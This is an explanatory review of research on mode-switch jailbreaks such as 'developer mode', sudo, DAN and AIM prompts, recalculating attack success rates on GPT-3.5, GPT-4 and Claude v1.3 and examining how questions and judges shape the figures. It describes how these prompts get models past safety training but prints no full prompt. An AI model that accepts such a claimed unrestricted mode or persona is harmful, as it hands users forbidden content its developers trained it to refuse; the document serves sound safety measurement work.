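# How well mode-switch jailbreaks work: measured success across model versions, languages and open-weight models

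## Mode-switch prompts and how their success is measured

A mode-switch jailbreak is a message telling an AI chatbot that it now runs in a "developer mode", or some other state without restrictions, so that it will answer requests it normally refuses. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the earliest developer-mode prompt collected by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Do Anything Now* dates from 8 February 2023. Their collection contains 1,405 jailbreak prompts from forums, chat servers and prompt-sharing websites. Researchers began to measure how often such prompts work that spring, and found that success depended heavily on the model. When Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tried a popular developer-mode prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered just over half of their forbidden test questions, while Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none.

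### Safety training, refusal and the jailbreak prompt

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its behaviour in stages. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), developers typically start by training the model on a huge quantity of internet text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good answers. After that, they collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its scores as the reward in further training. This last procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

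Safety training is the part of the later training stages that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for disinformation or help with a crime. It changes how the model tends to respond, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned from internet text. NIST describes attacks designed to recover abilities that the later training was meant to curb.

A jailbreak prompt is a text meant to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. The survey *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) traces the word to smartphones, whose owners "jailbreak" them to remove the manufacturer's software restrictions. NIST's definition is a little wider and covers any direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as refusal.

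Wei and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to "competing objectives". Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. NIST puts role play in the same category. Mode-switch prompts plausibly work the same way, because they tell the model to behave as an unrestricted system would, and earlier training has rewarded it for following instructions.

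The modes borrow their names from ordinary computing. On Unix-like systems, the command "sudo" runs a program with an administrator's rights, and many devices have a real developer mode that unlocks extra functions. The operating system records who holds which rights and enforces them. A chat has no such record for a message to alter. NIST points out that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a user who claims special rights in a chat has only added a sentence to the input. The model's parameters stay the same, and whether the sentence changes the answer depends on how the developers trained the model.

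### Templates and attempts

Most jailbreak prompts that people share are reusable templates, with fixed wording into which each test question is inserted. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that sets a fictional scene and leaves a gap at the end. One attempt consists of filling the gap with a question that the model's usage policy forbids, sending the combined text, and recording the response.

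Because the wording of each template stays fixed while the questions vary, researchers can run every template against every question and then compare the templates. Liu and colleagues made 31,200 attempts this way, running each combination of 78 templates and 40 questions five times on each of two models.

A person, a keyword-matching rule or another model then judges which responses count. Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand as refusals, harmful on-topic answers, or unclear. The unclear category covers cases in which the model misunderstood the request or wrote about something else. Judges make errors that can change a success rate considerably, but their verdicts are treated as correct in the calculations below.

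### Modes and personas

A mode-switch prompt is a jailbreak prompt that claims the model is now in a developer, sudo or other unrestricted mode. A persona prompt is a jailbreak prompt that assigns the model a character who has no rules, and it may also claim that the model is in such a mode.

The best-known persona is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Shen and colleagues say the original prompt turns ChatGPT into a character of that name and repeats that the character need not obey the usual rules. AIM, short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian", is also a character, in this case an immoral one, and its prompt contains no claim about a mode. In a pure developer-mode prompt, the assistant remains the assistant, and the user claims that the software around it has changed state.

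Few prompts rely on the mode claim alone, though. On 13 April 2023 the two prompts with the most votes on the sharing site Jailbreak Chat were "Dev Mode v2" and AIM, and Wei and colleagues tested both. They describe all four prompts they took from the site as centred on role play, in the spirit of DAN. They describe Dev Mode v2 as combining role play, an instruction to ignore content policy, and a "Developer Mode" label on the unrestricted answers. Its success rate therefore reflects all of these elements together, including the mode claim. To isolate the effect of the claim, a researcher would have to test the same template with and without it. Wei and colleagues made such comparisons for several other techniques but not for this one.

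Shen and colleagues found a similar mixture in a much larger collection. They measured how similar the prompts were in wording and used an algorithm to group them into "communities". The original DAN prompt and its near copies ended up in one community, the developer-mode prompts in a second, and a third has "aim" as its leading keyword. This grouping supports treating the three as different kinds of prompt. But the developer-mode prompts were on average more than twice as long as the DAN prompts, 934 tokens against 426, and the extra text added tactics such as deception and demands that the model always give an answer. The keywords of yet another community include both "betterdan" and "mode". A figure for "DAN-style prompts" may therefore cover prompts that also claim a mode, and a figure for "developer mode" nearly always covers prompts that also use some kind of persona.

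### The taxonomy of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts, collected from Jailbreak Chat between February and late April 2023, into ten patterns of three types. Three of the researchers first classified the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing guide, then met to settle their disagreements and revise the categories. Pretending prompts change the setting of the conversation but keep the task of answering the forbidden question. Attention-shifting prompts also change the task, for example from answering a question to continuing a story. Privilege-escalation prompts are meant to make the model drop its restrictions outright.

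| Type | Patterns | Share of the 78 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Character role play, assumed responsibility, research experiment | 97.44% |
| Attention shifting | Text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution, translation | 6.41% |
| Privilege escalation | Superior model, sudo mode, simulate jailbreaking | 17.96% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one prompt can belong to several types. Of the prompts, 76 used pretending and 14 used privilege escalation. The attempt counts that Liu and colleagues report for each pattern imply that ten of the 14 invoked a superior model, two a sudo mode and two a simulated jailbreak. Only two prompts in the collection did not use pretending. One asked the model to predict the output of a computer program. The other directly asked it to simulate a developer mode and was the only one of the 14 without role play.

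The count of privilege escalation prompts is the closest this literature has to a count of mode-switch prompts, but the two categories only partly overlap. Most privilege escalation prompts use the "superior model" pattern, and a prompt can invoke a more powerful model without mentioning a mode. The collection also comes from one website over about ten weeks, so 17.96% is the type's share of what enthusiasts posted there, which may differ from what people typed into ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues found high success rates for the type on the OpenAI models of that spring, but 13 of the 14 prompts also used role play, so those rates cannot be attributed to the privilege claim alone.

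Some classifications don't separate mode switching from other kinds of jailbreak. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) classifies jailbreaks by the level of language they exploit, from spelling up to meaning in context, and puts Dev Mode, AIM and the DAN variants all in its top, "pragmatic" class. NIST lists DAN and AIM as examples of role play, and its list of manual techniques has no separate entry for mode claims. A success rate for "pragmatic" or "role-play" attacks therefore doesn't show how well mode switching works on its own, even if mode-switch prompts were among those tested.

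### Three rates from one experiment

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test attempts in which the model gives the forbidden answer:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The definition doesn't specify which attempts to count, and researchers commonly report three versions. The baseline rate is the share of the same questions that the model answers without a jailbreak prompt. The average rate pools attempts across all the templates in the study. The best-prompt rate is the ASR of the most successful template.

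To see how far these measures can diverge, suppose a researcher combines each of ten forbidden questions with each of three templates and tries each combination once on one model.

| Condition | Answered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No template (baseline) | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Template A | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Template B | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Template C | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| All templates together | 12 of 30 | 40% |

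The same model, tested on the same day, has a baseline rate of 20%, an average rate of 40% and a best-prompt rate of 90%. The average rate depends on the prompts tested as much as on the model. If the researcher adds seven old templates that never succeed, the average falls to 12 successes in 100 attempts, or 12%, although the model has not become any safer and template A works as well as before.

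Template C does worse than no template at all, which also happens in real tests. Shen and colleagues found that for some categories of question, the success rate was higher without a jailbreak prompt than the average with one. In one case, ChatGPT wrote campaign emails when asked plainly but declined when a jailbreak prompt gave it a character with a different purpose.

Luck inflates the best-prompt rate, especially when there are few questions, because researchers pick the winner after seeing the results. To guard against this, Wei and colleagues took the top three of their 30 methods from a set of 32 questions and reran them on 317 new ones, where the rates stayed broadly similar. They also reported an even more generous figure, which counts a question as a success if any tested method worked on it. In the invented example, that figure would be 100% if template B worked on the one question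 where template A failed. This figure is relevant to an attacker willing to try many templates. For somebody who pastes in one prompt from a forum, the relevant number is that prompt's ASR, and comparing it with the baseline rate shows how much the prompt contributed.

For GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, Shen and colleagues report a baseline success rate of 41.0%, an average of 68.5% across 55 templates, and 99.8% for the best prompt.

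### Snapshots

Every such figure also applies to a particular version of a model. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model offered through a vendor's programming interface, which lets other software send text to the model. The date is usually part of the name, so gpt-4-0314 is GPT-4 as of 14 March 2023. A shorter name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, points to a snapshot, and the vendor can change which one. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), reproduces documentation in which gpt-3.5-turbo points to the June 2023 snapshot and is due to switch to a November one on 11 December. A program that kept calling gpt-3.5-turbo would have started using a different model that day, with no change in its own code.

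Two snapshots of the same model can behave very differently. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and it became less willing to answer sensitive questions. Jailbreak tests of "GPT-4" run in April and July could therefore give different results and both be correct.

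OpenAI still changes which model the name "chat-latest" refers to. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the name stands for the latest model in ChatGPT's paid plans. OpenAI updated it on 24 June 2026, when the company described it as the latest of ChatGPT's "Instant" models, and again on 7 October. On 24 November, OpenAI switched the name to a newer model and promised regular updates.

ChatGPT can also change while its model's name stays the same, because OpenAI can revise the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message, and any filters that check inputs and outputs. OpenAI also revises the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) include an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, listed separately from any model launch. A new version does not by itself alter a model, but it changes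 what OpenAI trains the next one to do.

Researchers have accounted for model updates with varying care. Shen and colleagues named the dated snapshots they tested. Wei and colleagues collected the data for each model within six days and randomised the order of their queries, so that an unannounced update would not favour one prompt over another. Liu and colleagues name GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 without snapshot dates, which makes their experiment harder to repeat on the same models.

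## The first measurements, in early 2023

Three groups measured how well jailbreak prompts, including developer-mode prompts, worked on the models that OpenAI offered in the spring of 2023. Liu and colleagues tested nearly every prompt posted on one prompt-sharing website against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Wei and colleagues tested the most popular prompts from the same site with a short list of hard requests, and included Anthropic's Claude for comparison. Shen and colleagues spent a year building a much larger collection and tested a sample of it on the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of these models, so the measured rates don't describe current ones, but they are the baseline for any claim that mode-switch prompts have become weaker or stronger.

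### Seventy-eight prompts and forty questions

Liu and colleagues wrote five questions for each of eight of the uses that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time: illegal activities, harmful content, fraud and deception, adult content, political campaigning or lobbying, privacy violations, unlawful practices such as unqualified medical advice, and high-risk government decisions. The 40 questions vary widely in how alarming they are. One in the fraud category asks for help designing an investment scam, while one in the campaigning category only asks how best to reach young voters.

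With 78 templates and five repeats of each combination, the researchers made 15,600 attempts per model. The repeats matter because they left the models on default settings, with the temperature at 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, and at 1 a model can refuse a question on one try and answer it on the next. The researchers read the responses themselves and counted a success when a response broke the policy in question.

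The table below compares their results for role play with those for the three privilege-escalation patterns, which are the closest to mode switching. The right-hand column gives the results recalculated without campaigning and government decisions, two categories in which neither model ever refused.

| Pattern | Prompts | Success, all eight categories | Success, six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
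| Simulated jailbreak | 2 | 374 of 400 (93.5%) | 274 of 300 (91.3%) |
| Superior model | 10 | 1,866 of 2,000 (93.3%) | 1,366 of 1,500 (91.1%) |
| Sudo mode | 2 | 340 of 400 (85.0%) | 240 of 300 (80.0%) |
| Character role play | 70 | 12,236 of 14,000 (87.4%) | 8,736 of 10,500 (83.2%) |

Liu and colleagues do not say which model their pattern counts come from, but the counts fit only GPT-3.5. The single translation prompt has 25 attempts per category, which is five questions asked five times each on one model. Two models would give 50. That model cannot be GPT-4, because the role-play prompts alone succeeded 12,236 times, more than the 11,638 successes on GPT-4 across all 78 prompts. The 85.0% success rate for sudo mode is therefore a GPT-3.5 figure based on two prompts, and the experiment gives no sudo-mode figure for GPT-4.

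The two sudo prompts also had very different success rates. For each question, Liu and colleagues report the average number of successes in five tries and what they call the variance between prompts, although the values only make sense as standard deviations. With only two prompts, these figures are enough to calculate both scores. For example, an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 2 means that one prompt succeeded five times and the other once. By this calculation, at least one of the two prompts succeeded on all five tries for each of the 40 questions. If it was always the same prompt, its success rate was 100% and the other's was 70%, which averages to 85%.

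Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high success rates of "superior model" and "simulated jailbreak" prompts. A prompt that claims the highest level of access gains more if the model accepts the claim, and most of these prompts also use role play, which makes them more elaborate. Together, the 14 privilege-escalation prompts succeeded 92.1% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 86.1% for the other 64. Without the two categories that GPT-3.5 never refused, the rates were 89.5% and 81.5%.

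Sudo mode fits the explanation badly, however. It claims administrator's rights more literally than any other pattern, yet its success rate was slightly below the average for all 78 prompts. The pattern has only two templates, so one weak template is enough to cause that, and the result is weak evidence either way. The most useful test in the collection would have been the prompt that simply asked for a developer mode, with no character attached, but the paper reports success by pattern, which combines that prompt's result with others.

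### The average for GPT-4

In the text of their paper, Liu and colleagues put GPT-4's average success rate at 87.20% and call it high. Their own counts give a lower number. GPT-4's successes in the eight categories, from the most to the least often answered, were:

1,950 + 1,950 + 1,491 + 1,367 + 1,358 + 1,354 + 1,286 + 882 = 11,638

GPT-4's total is 74.6% of 15,600 attempts. The GPT-3.5 total is 13,603, or 87.2%, so the paper's text evidently gives the GPT-3.5 rate for GPT-4. Elsewhere, in a comparison with unmodified questions, the researchers give the correct 74.6%. Quoting 87.2% for GPT-4 makes it look exactly as vulnerable as GPT-3.5.

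Both rates also include the campaigning and government questions. The researchers noticed that OpenAI seemed to enforce no restriction in those categories and drew no conclusions from them, but left them in the averages. All 3,900 attempts per model on these questions succeeded, which is not evidence that the prompts worked. Removing them gives a better idea of how often a template overcame an actual refusal.

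| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight categories | 13,603 of 15,600 (87.2%) | 11,638 of 15,600 (74.6%) |
| Six categories with some refusals | 9,703 of 11,700 (82.9%) | 7,738 of 11,700 (66.1%) |

Excluding the two unrestricted categories changes the baseline even more. Liu and colleagues also sent GPT-4 the 40 questions without any template, five times each, and it answered 58 of 200, or 29.0%. Fifty of those answers came from the two unrestricted categories. In the other six, GPT-4 answered 8 of 150, about 5%, and five of the eight were on adult content. A typical template from Jailbreak Chat thus raised GPT-4's answer rate in these six categories from about 5% to 66%, a much larger increase than the published one from 29.0% to 74.6%.

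The paper reports that GPT-4 stopped 15.50% of jailbreak attempts relative to GPT-3.5. This figure is the unweighted average of the percentage reductions in the eight categories, two of which had no reduction. Counted over all attempts, GPT-4 gave 1,965 fewer forbidden answers than GPT-3.5, a reduction of 14.4%. In the six categories with some refusals, the reduction was 20.3%. By any of these measures, most of the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2023 still worked on GPT-4.

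The comparison by category is less reliable than the totals. Liu and colleagues report the steepest fall, 38.4%, for harmful content, but their category counts for GPT-3.5 are inconsistent. In the breakdown by pattern, the 70 role-play prompts have 1,284 successes on unlawful practices. The other eight prompts had only 200 attempts between them in that category, so the total could not have exceeded 1,484, yet the comparison of model versions lists 1,546. Both columns of that comparison run in descending order, so a plausible explanation is that somebody sorted them separately and mismatched the GPT-3.5 counts with their labels. That error would not change the sums over all categories. Harmful content probably still had the steepest fall, since GPT-4's rate there, 45.2%, is far below its rate in every other category.

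### The DAN series

People on forums kept rewriting the DAN persona prompt and numbering the versions. Liu and colleagues tested four of them with 200 attempts each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 all 200 times. Without the 50 attempts on questions that the models always answered, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts (29%), while the three later versions succeeded in 97% to 100%.

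The researchers read this as an arms race in which OpenAI learned to block the older versions and users responded with new ones. They may be right, but the dates they list don't show it very clearly. Versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 are all dated 25 February 2023, and DAN 9.0 is dated only nine days later. The difference between 93 and 196 successes could equally come from the wording. Either way, a prompt's name is a poor guide to its success rate, since two texts called DAN, with the same date on the same website, differed by a factor of two.

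### Thirty-two requests and Claude v1.3

Wei and colleagues instead used few prompts and 32 requests chosen to be hard. They took all 16 examples of harmful requests that OpenAI used in its GPT-4 report to show how the model had improved. They adapted the other 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records people's deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. The requests range from vandalism and fraudulent expense claims to chemical weapons. The researchers expected the models to perform best on these requests because OpenAI and Anthropic had used similar examples in safety training.

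With no jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered one of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. The requests include no campaigning questions, which would have inflated the averages.

Wei and colleagues tested the GPT models between 26 April and 1 May 2023, and Claude from 2 to 6 May. They set the temperature to 0, so that a model always chooses the most probable next word, and collected one response per request. For Claude, they replaced each mention of ChatGPT and OpenAI in the templates with Claude and Anthropic, which kept prompts from failing merely because they named another company or its model. They judged the responses without considering whether the information in a harmful answer was accurate or useful.

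The four templates from Jailbreak Chat were "Dev Mode v2", a longer variant called "Dev Mode with Rant", and two persona prompts without a claim about a mode, AIM and "Evil Confidant". These are the success rates, as shares of the 32 requests:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev Mode v2 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Dev Mode with Rant | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| AIM | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
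| Evil Confidant | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No jailbreak prompt | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With 32 requests, each one counts for about three percentage points. On GPT-4, the two developer-mode prompts differed by a single request, 17 against 16, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. On GPT-3.5, the longer variant had a larger lead, 31 to 25.

On GPT-4, the persona prompt AIM succeeded in 24 of 32 cases, more than either developer-mode prompt, while the other persona prompt, Evil Confidant, never succeeded. A prompt therefore did not need to claim a mode to get past GPT-4 in spring 2023, but a persona alone did not guarantee success.

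All four templates did worse on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues contrast this with more intricate techniques, which tended to work on GPT-4 but fail on GPT-3.5 because the older model could not follow them. Developer-mode and persona prompts are long-winded but ordinary English, which GPT-3.5 had no trouble understanding. GPT-4's greater capability therefore did not help these prompts, and its better safety training made them less effective.

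The researchers ran two further checks on three methods, including AIM but not the developer-mode prompts. On 317 new requests, AIM succeeded 86% of the time with GPT-4 and never with Claude. They also reran the three methods on GPT-4 with the temperature at 1 and five responses per request, and AIM scored 0.76, almost exactly its earlier rate. The developer-mode figures rest on one response to each of 32 requests, which is enough to show that the prompts worked on GPT-4 about half the time, but not to distinguish 45% from 60%.

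In a small side experiment, Wei and colleagues wrote two requests for people's personal information and two that invited the model to make up personal details about itself, and recorded whether each method succeeded on at least one request in each pair. GPT-4 gave personal information when asked plainly, but not when either developer-mode prompt or AIM came before the same requests. Dev Mode v2 did get GPT-4 to invent details about itself, which a plain request did not. Two requests of each kind are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results show again that a jailbreak template can make a forbidden answer less likely.

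### Why Claude refused

On Claude v1.3, Dev Mode with Rant succeeded on three of 32 requests (9%), and the other three templates from Jailbreak Chat succeeded on none. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack on this model had a success rate of 0%, which is inconsistent with their Dev Mode with Rant result.

The researchers attribute Claude's resistance to targeted training, and cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. To see whether the model could still do an ordinary task, they also put a harmless control question, whose answer is "unicorn", into every template. The results give some idea of how the training worked. The researchers write that Claude refused even this question under the role-play attacks. In their detailed results, it refused with AIM and Evil Confidant but answered correctly with both developer-mode prompts.

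Claude seems to have refused any prompt that used the AIM or Evil Confidant template, whatever the request. With the two developer-mode templates, it answered the harmless control question but refused 32 of 32 harmful requests with one and 29 of 32 with the other, which suggests that these refusals depended on the request as well as the template. The evidence for this difference is weak because there was only one control question.

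The zeros are weak evidence of Claude's resistance to other methods. Combinations of unrelated techniques succeeded on up to 84% of the requests, and for every request at least one of the methods that Wei and colleagues tried got an answer. They conclude that training a model against one family of attacks protects it from that family but not from others. The strongest combination against GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of the requests, so the gap between the two companies' models was much smaller than with prompts from Jailbreak Chat, which almost never worked on Claude v1.3 but often worked on GPT-4.

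### A year of prompts from the wild

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Researchers call these in-the-wild prompts, to distinguish them from prompts built in a laboratory. They classified 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mostly because users had tagged them as jailbreaks or posted them in places devoted to jailbreaks. To check the classification, three people independently sorted a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones, and they agreed almost perfectly.

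Most people who wrote the jailbreak prompts were amateurs. The prompts came from 803 accounts, and 79% of those accounts posted only one. But 28 accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user published 36 versions over 250 days. On FlowGPT, a website that required people to say which model a prompt was for, 90% of the jailbreak prompts targeted GPT-3.5 and less than 3% targeted GPT-4. The high rates on GPT-4 below therefore come mainly from prompts written for other models.

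Shen and colleagues measured the similarity between prompts using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and linked pairs whose similarity exceeded 0.5. An algorithm then found 131 communities in the resulting network. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and a typical small community lasted 42 days. The researchers named 11 larger communities and concentrated on those.

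The developer-mode community, named "Advanced", has prompts dating from 8 February to 15 November 2023. That span of 280 days is the longest of the 11 communities. Its prompts are also the second most similar to one another, so people evidently kept copying one text with small changes. The original DAN community is a little older, but its last prompt dates from 11 October. The persistence of the developer-mode prompts is weak evidence that they worked. Users drop prompts that fail, but they may also keep sharing one because of its reputation.

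### The test of 107,250 attempts

From each of the 11 communities, Shen and colleagues took five prompts: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two at random. This is a fairer way to choose than taking the most popular, because it includes early attempts and late variants that nobody voted for. For the questions, they took 13 categories from OpenAI's usage policy, asked GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each, and reviewed the results by hand. They sent every combination five times:

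13 categories × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 communities × 5 prompts = 107,250 attempts per model

The researchers had too many responses to read by hand, so they used ChatGLM, a smaller language model, to judge them, after comparing its judgments with 400 labels of their own. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question. For example, a response that explained what a harmful tool is but gave no steps for making one counted as a failure.

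GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both averaged 0.685 over all 55 prompts, and GPT-4's baseline was 0.442 against 0.410 for GPT-3.5. Taken at face value, these averages mean that GPT-4 was no harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5 and slightly more likely to answer forbidden questions when asked plainly.

That impression comes from mixing two sorts of question. In six categories (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations) both models refused at least three-quarters of the plain questions. In the other seven, which include legal and financial advice, political lobbying and pornography, they often answered without any prompting. The category rates that Shen and colleagues publish can be averaged separately for the two groups:

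| Categories | GPT-3.5, baseline | GPT-3.5, with prompts | GPT-4, baseline | GPT-4, with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Six mostly refused | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Other seven | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

On questions the models had learned to refuse, the average in-the-wild prompt raised the answer rate from roughly 10% to more than 50%, and GPT-4 resisted slightly better than GPT-3.5. On the other seven categories, the prompts added less than ten percentage points, and GPT-4 answered more often than GPT-3.5. These differences offset each other, so the two models' overall averages are almost identical. In political lobbying, the prompts lowered the answer rate on both models from about 97% to about 90%.

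The best prompts did far better than the average. On GPT-3.5, 15 of the 55 prompts had success rates above 0.95 and 37 were above 0.80. Five prompts exceeded 0.95 on both models. One of the strongest was the best prompt from the developer-mode community, which reached 0.994 on GPT-3.5 and 0.989 on GPT-4. With 1,950 attempts per model, it failed about 12 times on GPT-3.5 and about 21 times on GPT-4.

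These rates are for the best of five developer-mode prompts, and a person who copied one at random in the spring of 2023 might have done considerably worse. The best prompt from another community, "Toxic", whose leading keyword is "aim", did equally well, with rates of 0.992 and 0.999. Claiming a mode therefore gave no special advantage, as in the smaller experiment by Wei and colleagues. Length doesn't explain the success of the long developer-mode prompts either, since Shen and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.156) between a prompt's length and its success rate, and that correlation could easily be chance.

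They also tested 129 prompts drawn at random from the small communities on GPT-3.5. These averaged 0.644, not far below the well-known families, and 16 of them exceeded 0.95, so little-known prompts could also work on GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2023. But on OpenAI's November 2023 snapshot, even most of the 55 well-known prompts failed almost every time.

### Agreement between the studies

In all three experiments, the prompts greatly raised the success rate on questions that models normally refused. For GPT-4, the average template raised it from 5% to 66% in the data of Liu and colleagues, excluding the unrestricted categories, and from 13% to 55% in the six comparable categories of Shen and colleagues. Wei and colleagues found that Dev Mode v2 raised it from 3% to 53%. These figures are close, considering how differently the groups worked.

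They also agree that the choice of template greatly affected the success rate. On GPT-4, the four templates that Wei and colleagues took from one website ranged from 0% to 75%, and the two sudo prompts of Liu and colleagues may have differed by 30 points on GPT-3.5. No group found a single success rate for "developer mode" or "DAN" as a whole.

Two of the groups found that GPT-4 was clearly safer than GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues found no improvement in their overall average and a small improvement of five points on the six categories that both models mostly refused. GPT-4 seems to have resisted these prompts somewhat better in the spring of 2023, though how much better depended on the questions.

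The figures for developer-mode prompts on GPT-4 differ too much to combine into one success rate. One group measured 0.53 and another 0.989, using prompts of the same family on what was probably the same version of the model, since OpenAI released its next dated snapshots only in June.

GPT-4 answered many of the questions of Shen and colleagues without a jailbreak, but this explains little of the gap. Even if all of the roughly 21 failures of the best developer-mode prompt fell in the six mostly refused categories, it would still have succeeded there in more than 97% of 900 attempts. The rest of the gap reflects several differences between the studies, and nobody has separated their effects. Shen and colleagues reported the best of five prompts after the test, whereas the other group chose its prompts in advance by popularity. The other group's 32 requests came from the two companies' own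 safety work and people judged the responses, while GPT-4 wrote the 390 questions of Shen and colleagues and a language model judged the responses. The wording of the two templates also differed, by an amount that cannot be determined from the published rates.

The prompts are not independent samples either. All 78 templates that Liu and colleagues tested come from Jailbreak Chat, as do the four that Wei and colleagues took from the web, and the collection of Shen and colleagues includes 79 prompts from the same site. Some prompts very likely appear in two or three of the experiments, so part of any agreement between the results may come from testing the same prompts more than once.

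Pooling the attempts would be worse, because the larger experiment would dominate the result. Dev Mode v2 succeeded on 17 of 32 requests, and the best prompt in the "Advanced" community succeeded on about 1,929 of 1,950. The pooled success rate would be 98%, and GPT-4's 14 refusals in the smaller experiment would barely affect it.

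## How questions, judges and repeated sampling change the figure

A published success rate depends on the model and the template, but also on which questions the researchers ask, who judges the responses, how many responses they collect, and what text comes before the prompt. Each of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same model and template.

### Questions the model would answer anyway

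In Shen and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, the effect of in-the-wild jailbreak prompts depended heavily on the question. The prompts raised the average answer rate on illegal activity from 0.053 to 0.517, but lowered it on political lobbying, which the model hardly ever refused, from 0.967 to 0.896. The success rate with the prompts is still higher for lobbying, which makes them seem more effective there. Averaging the two categories gives 0.71, which is well above the rate for illegal activity and well below the rate for lobbying.

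The size of the distortion depends on the share of permissive questions. If a fraction *w* of the questions are permissive, then:

overall rate = *w* × rate on permissive questions + (1 − *w*) × rate on refused questions

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 answered every attempt in two of the eight categories, so *w* was 0.25. Its overall rate was 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.661 = 0.746, where 0.661 is its rate in the other six categories. Even if every template had failed in those six, the overall rate would have been 25%. Permissive questions also make models look more alike. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by 16.8 percentage points in the six categories with some refusals, but by only 12.6 points across all eight.

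Baseline rates for the same model can differ just as much. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, 160 forbidden questions, ten in each of 16 categories. With no jailbreak prompt, it answered 31% of them. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) sent the same model 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set, and it answered none. The judges also differed, so the questions may not explain the whole gap, but either baseline alone would give a very misleading idea of the model.

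Some questions are poor tests of a jailbreak. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so one topic is counted many times. Another set includes a question about using cannabis edibles, which GPT-4 readily discusses. Shen and colleagues' set includes a question asking whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", with no symptoms given. No model can answer that properly, so the result depends on whether the judge requires a real answer or only the absence of a refusal.

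To avoid these problems, Souly and colleagues compiled 313 questions that the latest models from the major vendors all refused. They kept only questions with checkable answers that a person with internet access could write up within an hour. Choosing refused questions keeps the baseline close to zero, but the success rate on them doesn't show how well a jailbreak works on milder requests, which some models also refuse.

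### Keyword rules, human labels and model judges

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which counts a response as a success unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Early jailbreak studies often used one. The rule is fast and gives the same result every time, but it detects only the wording of a refusal, so it also counts responses that change the subject, misunderstand the question or decline in unusual words as successes.

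Park and colleagues compared a keyword rule and a GPT-4 judge with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 92 and the keyword rule on 62. They also report how often each judge called a failure a success (the false positive rate) and how often it called a success a failure (the false negative rate). These percentages fit only one split of the 100 responses, 38 successes and 62 failures, from which the number of successes that each judge would report follows:

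| Judge | Successes reported | Correct | Wrong | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three experts | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 36 | 33 | 3 | 5 |
| Keyword rule | 66 | 33 | 33 | 5 |

The same 100 responses would thus have produced a success rate of 36% or 66%, depending on the judge. GPT-4's total is close to the experts' partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out, which they won't do at every success rate. In general:

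measured rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

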